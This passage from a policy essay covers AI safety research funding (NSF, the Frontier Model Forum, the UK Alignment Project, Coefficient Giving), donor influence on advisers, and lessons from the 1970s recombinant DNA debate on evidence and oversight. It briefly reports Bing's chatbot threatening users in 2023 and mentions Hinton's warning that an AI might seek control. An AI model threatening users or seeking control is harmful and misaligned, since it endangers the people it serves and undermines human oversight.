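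| Frontier Model Forum (AI companies) | Extinction statement | 25 October 2023 | 5 months | Over $10 million | Faster progress; promises made at the White House |
| British institute, systemic safety grants | Extinction statement | May 2024 | 12 months | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Making society more resilient |
| British institute, Alignment Project | Extinction statement | 30 July 2025 | 26 months | £15 million, later £27 million | Powerful systems must do what people intend |
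| AI Forge (US military and science agencies) | Extinction statement | June 2026 | About 3 years | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project | National security |

Funders took similar amounts of time to choose their first recipients after announcing a programme: about five and a half months for the Future of Life Institute, six for the companies, under seven for the Alignment Project and eight for the National Science Foundation. They differed much more in how long they took to decide to create a programme.

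### What followed the White House's advice

In October 2016 the White House advised the government to invest in research on AI's longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was the obvious agency to do this because it funds much of American academic computer science. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sorted the abstracts of 500 randomly chosen NSF grants, 100 for each year from 2018 to 2022. It estimated that about 6% of the AI money went to making systems robust and safe, with no clear trend over time.

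Those figures are rough, because the sample had only 100 abstracts a year, some of them not about AI, and so included only a handful of safety grants. It also starts too late to show any rise in 2017. But the safety category included work on ordinary reliability, such as whether an image recogniser still works in unfamiliar conditions, so the share for long-term risks must have been smaller.

The NSF opened its first programme devoted to AI safety on 27 February 2023, more than six years after the White House's advice. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for systems that researchers could show to be safe with rigorous evidence. It excluded projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance.

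The pause letter reached the news a month after the $20 million NSF programme was announced, so it can't have prompted the programme. ChatGPT probably didn't either. The Alignment Forum announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, described "a year of negotiation", which puts the start in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It also called the support of Open Philanthropy, which gave $5 million, essential. Other advocates were lobbying the NSF at about the same time. In January 2022, Murphy (2022) asked readers of *Help expand funding for AI Safety by coordinating on NSF response* to help persuade a different NSF programme to adopt AI safety as a topic.

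The NSF announced its first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects, on 31 October 2023, the day after President Biden signed his executive order. Applications had been due on 26 May, four days before the extinction statement, though a newspaper reader could easily have taken the grants for a response to that year's warnings. Most of the winners proposed work on systems such as driverless cars, robots and power grids, and only a Harvard project mentioned ChatGPT.

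Funders acted faster on a later recommendation. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a programme on understanding how models reach their outputs, controlling them, and making them withstand attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched AI Forge with the NSF eleven months later, in June 2026, and traces the programme to that sentence in the plan (DARPA, 2026). The 2016 advice recommended long-term research in general, while the 2025 plan named the agency, its partners and the topics.

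The NSF's stated reasons for AI Forge are national security and companies' neglect of problems with no immediate commercial use. The NSF doesn't mention extinction, but one of the programme's stated aims is "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". Redwood Research, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy has long supported, did pioneering work on AI control, so safety researchers probably influenced what the programme pays for, even if they didn't persuade anyone to start it. AI Forge had closed its first funding cycle by August 2026.

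### Companies and the British institute

Senior people at all four companies behind the Frontier Model Forum's fund (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the extinction statement, so here too the signatories and the funders overlapped. In the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the companies described the money as a way to keep their White House promise to let outsiders look for weaknesses in their models. Four philanthropic partners, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also contributed.

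The AI Safety Fund has stayed small. It made its first grants in April 2024. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 second-round recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared a little over $5 million. The Forum published the list in December 2025, about a year after asking for proposals, and says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects. The fund was the companies' main joint offer to independent researchers, but it doesn't include what they spend on their own safety research.

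British ministers had set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce before most of the 2023 warnings, but that paid for the government's own work. Outside researchers waited until 2024 for a first set of small grants and until July 2025 for the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI follow human intentions. The project drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that the project's funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. One recipient was LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to design safer AI. Bengio had been warning the public about AI for two years before the programme existed.

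The institute said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, it said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.

### From $46 million to a billion

Open Philanthropy's spending grew far more than anyone else's. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. The 2023 estimate may cover a different set of grants, so the growth is clear only from 2024 onward.

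Donors' spending increased most, in dollars, in 2026. If they had mainly been reacting to the famous letters, it should have risen fastest in 2023 and 2024. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants attributes the increase to AI companies' unprecedented revenue, personal experience of using the models, and rapid progress in AI, especially in programming. Another reason is that many experts now expect very powerful AI sooner than they did, though this is a change in forecasts rather than a public appeal. The organisation also wants to help the field grow before other donors arrive.

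Grantmaking has also become quicker. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. That grant was about as large as the amount four of the world's richest AI companies and their partners initially committed together.

Other donors are giving more too. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list that one observer compiled from public information in summer 2026, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, after giving nothing in 2025. Many of the numbers are guesses, and some money appears twice.

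Much of this wealth comes from AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of money depended on two companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic had gone public by late November. AI progress makes scientists' warnings more believable and also makes the donors richer, so credibility and wealth would rise together even if no donor read the warnings. Because the money depends on AI companies, it could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was higher.

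### Who paid the advisers

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the people who explained AI to legislators. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technical experts in government. By autumn 2023 more than a dozen fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three of the four senators who ran the AI Insight Forums had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

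Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety in late 2022, about half a year before the center published the extinction statement. The RAND Corporation, which later helped draft the reporting rule in Biden's order, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. On 19 April, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed plan for AI licences to several members of a rival philanthropic network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He sent the email four weeks before Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency at a televised hearing.

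Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that advisers with these backers would steer legislators from bias and privacy towards licences that only the largest companies could obtain. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, also feared that Congress would neglect the harms of existing systems. He called the focus on cataclysmic risks "speculative science fiction" and complained that legislators might not know about the advisers' conflicts of interest.

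Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organization played no part in choosing or placing fellows and also funded people who didn't share its fears. He argued that rules on frontier models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said his organization didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. He added that Congress needed outside fellows because it had too few technical staff. The offices concerned said senators made their own decisions.

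The reply about screening is the weakest. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot is right about the shortage of staff, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* presents Horizon mainly as a response to it. Both sides are partly right about licences. A size threshold spares small firms, but a firm about to cross it would face costs that its larger rivals could pay more easily.

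None of this shows that donors bought anyone's opinion. Jason Matheny, RAND's head, had raised his concerns with the Senate before that spring's grants, but he had earlier been the founding director of a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy launched with $55 million. Donors seem to have picked people who already agreed with them and kept them employed for years until politicians wanted advice. If Kingdon was right about the need for a ready proposal, money given before 2023 may have affected the timing of oversight more than any of the letters did, because it paid for some of the people who had the proposals.

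The accusation later came from the right. Crozier (2026) wrote in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were financing groups that warned about AI. Trump's officials blamed effective altruism, the philanthropic movement close to Open Philanthropy, for spreading AI "doom". The officials' critics told Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, that this was a distraction from the public's own growing concern. By October the donors were more open, and Curi (2026) reported heavy spending on that year's elections in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

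### Compared with legislatures

The companies announced their fund 148 days after the extinction statement, and Biden signed his executive order five days later. The dates are close because the same White House talks led to both. Twenty-eight months after the statement, California's governor signed SB 53. The EU's AI Act came into force 14 months after the statement, but the Commission had proposed it two years before the statement. Congress had still not passed a general AI law 19 months after the statement.

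Public research funding did not come much faster than legislation. After the statement, the British Alignment Project came only two months before California's law, although ministers needed no new statute to create it and already had an institute to run it. AI Forge took longer than either. The NSF's programme looks quick only because a private donor had already spent a year negotiating for it when the public warnings began.

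## When expert reassurance delays oversight and when it speeds it

In the 1970s, after biologists warned about their own work, the United States first regulated genetic engineering by attaching safety rules to research grants. Some of those biologists later told the public that the danger was small, and Congress never passed the laws it had been drafting. The outcome of that dispute is known, but nobody can yet say who is right about the dangers of AI.

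### From a warning to rules in seven months

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague telephoned to object.

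Donald Fredrickson, who later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biology, recounts what happened next in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In July 1974, Berg and a small committee that included James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. They also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

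About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975. On the last morning they agreed that recombinant DNA work should resume "with appropriate safeguards", with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement. The next day the NIH's new committee adopted it at its first meeting as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in mid-1976.

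The scientists at Asilomar warned that the experiments might be dangerous but said that precautions could handle the danger. The warning had already started the process seven months earlier, when Berg's committee asked for guidelines. The reassurance probably sped up the rules, since it gave officials a finished text that most of the affected researchers had accepted. The NIH could also impose it without a vote in Congress.

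### The bills of 1977

The public was less reassured. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject ran scare headlines after Asilomar, and Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months later. The NIH guidelines bound only researchers with government grants, so private companies could ignore them. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that a federal interagency task force recommended comprehensive legislation. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields) notes that many researchers also wanted a law, and in spring 1977 urged Congress to set uniform rules for universities and industry.

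Kennedy's bill went much further than they had hoped. It would have created an 11-member national commission with power to license research and send inspectors, and would have required that six of the members had never worked as biological researchers. A milder House bill left the rules to the health secretary.

Scientists presented reassuring evidence that summer. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss reported that he had weakened K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, so much that it could multiply only under special conditions. About 50 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed unanimously that adding DNA to K12 could not turn it into an epidemic germ. At two other conferences, 277 participants signed protests against the bills. Walter Sullivan wrote in *Legislating the Laboratories* that some of the people who first raised the alarm now almost wished they hadn't. *Asilomar Across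 the Atlantic* recounts that Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, campaigned against any legislation.

Kennedy put off action on his bill in September, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). In New York that summer, Governor Hugh Carey vetoed a restrictive state bill after intense lobbying by biologists, including Norton Zinder, another member of Berg's committee. The scientists gave Carey a respectable reason for his veto, as scientists did for California's governor with SB 1047 in 2024.

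The reassurance passes the sequence test, but Congress had other reasons for failing to act. Xconomy mentions animosity between the chairman of a House committee and the chairman of the subcommittee shaping the bill. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for that subcommittee, complained in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that vocal scientists had misunderstood the bills, but he attributed the delay inside Congress to a "deluge" of amendments about minor procedures, and perhaps to inertia. He had good reason to blame the scientists for the whole failure, so his account is good evidence that they didn't cause it alone. Still, Time had expected a federal law to pass, and the biggest change between spring and autumn was in what the scientists were telling Congress.

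### Were the biologists right?

The Falmouth experts were right about the hazard. In the 15 years after Asilomar, none of the disasters debated there took place. Fredrickson argues that this shouldn't count, because a fair judge would use only what people knew at the time. The 1977 reassurance also passes that test, because it rested on laboratory work and trials with human volunteers, and the experts limited their conclusion to K12.

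The 1974 warning was also reasonable. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that scientists then had no firm basis for estimating the danger. He thinks the caution delayed research by two or three years at most.

It is harder to say whether the scientists were right to oppose a statute. Without one, the guidelines never bound private companies, although firms such as Genentech voluntarily sent proposals to the NIH for review. The field was also becoming commercial. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before Asilomar, and that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Nothing went wrong, mainly because the organisms were harmless.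 If they had been dangerous, voluntary rules that a leading laboratory broke under commercial pressure would have given people little protection.

### How much evidence to wait for

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for AI rules grounded in evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that officials who set the standard of evidence too high make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never released a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A long safe record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

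Casper and colleagues add that industries, including tobacco and fossil fuels, have used demands for more research to postpone rules. Bommasani and colleagues give the dates. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, only required packets to say that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had found the harm in their own research, but they supported organisations that called for further study. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

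Both histories show that an industry can use doubt to resist oversight. They are weaker evidence about honest uncertainty, because the tobacco and oil companies already had the evidence and misrepresented it, whereas much of the evidence about AI catastrophes doesn't exist yet. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not equating AI companies' motives with those of the older industries. The danger also turned out to be real in both cases, and a fair comparison would include false alarms. Kennedy's commission, for example, would have been an elaborate defence against a very small risk.

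The argument is more convincing when Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registering models and reporting incidents produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, and in February 2025 they found that Britain and the United States each had only one fully in place, a government AI institute.

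People who want to wait have good arguments too. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against. The investor Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wants officials to learn the "marginal risk" before writing new rules, meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do with existing computer systems. Rules based on a guess can also stay in force after the guess has been revised. The NIH did not substantially relax its restrictions until the end of 1978, which Walters says was partly because the 1976 guidelines had no clear procedure for revision.

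The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li, Narayanan and 15 other researchers wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, but they also favoured a registry and incident reports. Casper and colleagues object that the article gave regulators no specific role in these measures, and that five of the 17 had company ties it didn't disclose. The dispute is therefore largely about whether to make light measures compulsory now. One risk of compulsory reporting is that a company which must report every danger it finds may look less hard for dangers.

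### Who brings evidence to regulators

If companies asked for evidence in good faith, one might expect them to supply plenty of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study from November, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to federal agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. They used a language model to extract the citations and compared comments of equal length.

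Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that this pattern conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as "a potential delay tactic".

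The citation counts don't show whether the businesses that cited little were the ones asking regulators for more evidence, and the researchers did not check. A company can also describe its own tests without citing a publication, and a website may contain a serious technical report. The researchers also could not measure any effect on regulators, because many of the consultations haven't led to a rule. The study is better evidence against the fear that companies swamp agencies with technical literature that nobody else can match. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

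### When a lower estimate should change a decision

Suppose that a rule costs 10, in any unit, and would avert 40% of a harm of 1,000. If the harm were certain, the rule would save 400. If the harm has probability p, the rule saves 400 × p on average, so it is worth its cost when

400 × p > 10, which means p > 2.5%.

| Estimated probability of the harm | Average saving | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
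| 5% | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 3% | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 2.5% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 4 | 10 | −6 |

Suppose officials should adopt a rule only if they think the risk is above 2.5%. An expert who persuades them to lower their estimate from 5% to 3% has told them something important, but they should still adopt the rule. They should drop it if the expert persuades them that the risk is 1%. A newspaper could report either case as "expert says fears are exaggerated", and a minister who read only the headline wouldn't know whether the expert's estimate was above or below 2.5%.

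The same calculation applies when critics question how well the rule works rather than how likely the harm is. If they prove that the rule would avert only 4% of the harm, it saves 40 × p, so the probability must exceed 25% before the expected savings outweigh the cost, even though the harm is as likely as before. Officials who demand proof and act only when a harm is more likely than not, however, would reject the original rule at a probability of 20%, when it would save 80 on average for a cost of 10.

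The value of evidence can also be calculated. Suppose officials think the probability is either 1% or 5% and consider both equally likely. If they adopt the rule immediately, they gain 2 on average. If they could learn the true figure first, they would adopt the rule only at 5%, gaining 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 5 on average. The information is therefore worth up to 3. A reporting duty that supplied it and cost less than that would be worthwhile even if it averted no harm directly, provided the answer came before the harm did. This reasoning supports process rules such as reporting duties, and it is also the best argument for waiting.

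Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the inputs are invented. Raising the harm from 1,000 to a million lowers the threshold to 0.0025%, which could justify almost any rule. This is a serious objection to using such calculations for human extinction. But officials still have to judge the probability, even if they don't state a number. If they reject the rule in the example because they think the risk is too small, they are treating the probability as lower than 2.5%.

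### Size, date or remedy

The effect of reassurance depends partly on what the expert is reassuring people about. When biologists said in 1977 that the danger was small, Congress had a reason to drop its bills. AI researchers said in 2016 that the danger was distant, which gave the White House a reason to start later, although a distant danger justifies postponing only enforcement and not preparation. Li mostly criticized the remedy in SB 1047, and Newsom then asked her to help find a better one, which led to SB 53.

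Reassurance about how large AI's risks are or how soon they will arrive doesn't always delay oversight. Gary Marcus asked senators for a new agency even though he thought general AI might be 50 years away, and Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech in which he told people not to lose sleep over the risk of human extinction.

Many researchers hold a similar combination of opinions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience. Of these, 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have held both views. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a journalist who asked these respondents only whether the risks were overstated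 would have mistaken some of them for opponents of action.

### A draft that experts can accept

Reassurance is more likely to speed up oversight when officials have a written proposal that the reassuring experts support. The NIH had the Asilomar statement, and California's legislators had a bill they could rewrite to follow the recommendations of Li's group. If the experts oppose the only proposal, as in Congress in mid-1977, their reassurance can help defeat it. If officials have no proposal, as in 2016, there is little for reassurance to stop.

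In December 1977, during the dispute over DNA research, congressional staff and administration officials worked out a two-year bill that would have extended the NIH safety requirements to everyone, including companies, with a civil penalty of $5,000. Zimmerman reported that most scientists agreed with its aim and that Fredrickson had called it "the most promising solution yet proposed". According to the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, legislation to extend the guidelines was still before both houses in June 1978, and Congress never passed it. By calming fears about the research, scientists had probably also removed the urgency needed to pass even a mild bill they could accept.

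### Agreement among experts

Officials can act on reassurance quickly when experts agree. The near-unanimous vote at Asilomar produced rules within a day, and the unanimous finding at Falmouth gave opponents of the 1977 bills their best argument. Experts disagreed about SB 1047, so politicians on each side could quote a famous scientist.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an exception. In 1976, as biologists were approaching a national consensus, the city council persuaded Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pause some of the research while a board of eight residents studied it. The council let the work resume in February 1977, under standards that Time called only slightly stricter than the NIH's. *Asilomar Goes Underground* explains that the city treated the laboratories as a matter of local public health rather than national research policy. Expert agreement carries most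 weight with officials who regard a question as technical, whereas the councillors were concerned about local residents. Agreement can also fail to produce a law, as it did after the Senate hearing of July 2023, and it may count for little once a measure is identified with one political party.

AI experts are unlikely to agree soon. Field found that they fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a tool its owners can always switch off and another that expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The least worried respondents also knew least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea behind Hinton's warning that a machine might seek control as a step towards some other goal. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. It might, but worried people are also more likely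 to read about safety in the first place, so the survey can't show that reading would change anyone's mind.

### Warnings that come too early

A warning that doesn't come true can make officials less willing to listen to the next one, and David Sacks used a failed forecast this way in August 2025. But officials still took Anthropic's warning about Mythos seriously eight months later, probably because lost credibility matters less when they can check the danger themselves.

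The biologists' warning also did them less damage than Watson feared. Walters thinks it increased public confidence that scientists would be honest about new research, because they had raised the question before anyone was hurt. They had asked for a pause only until someone could evaluate the hazards, so lifting the restrictions was part of the original plan. Scientists who say in advance what evidence would reassure them can change their minds with less embarrassment than those who predict disaster.

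Reassurance can also come too early. Walters contrasts the biologists with the people who vouched for the blood supply in the early years of AIDS, and for beef as evidence grew that mad cow disease was spreading to humans. The NIH could relax its rules once it knew they were too strict, but nobody could reverse the infections.
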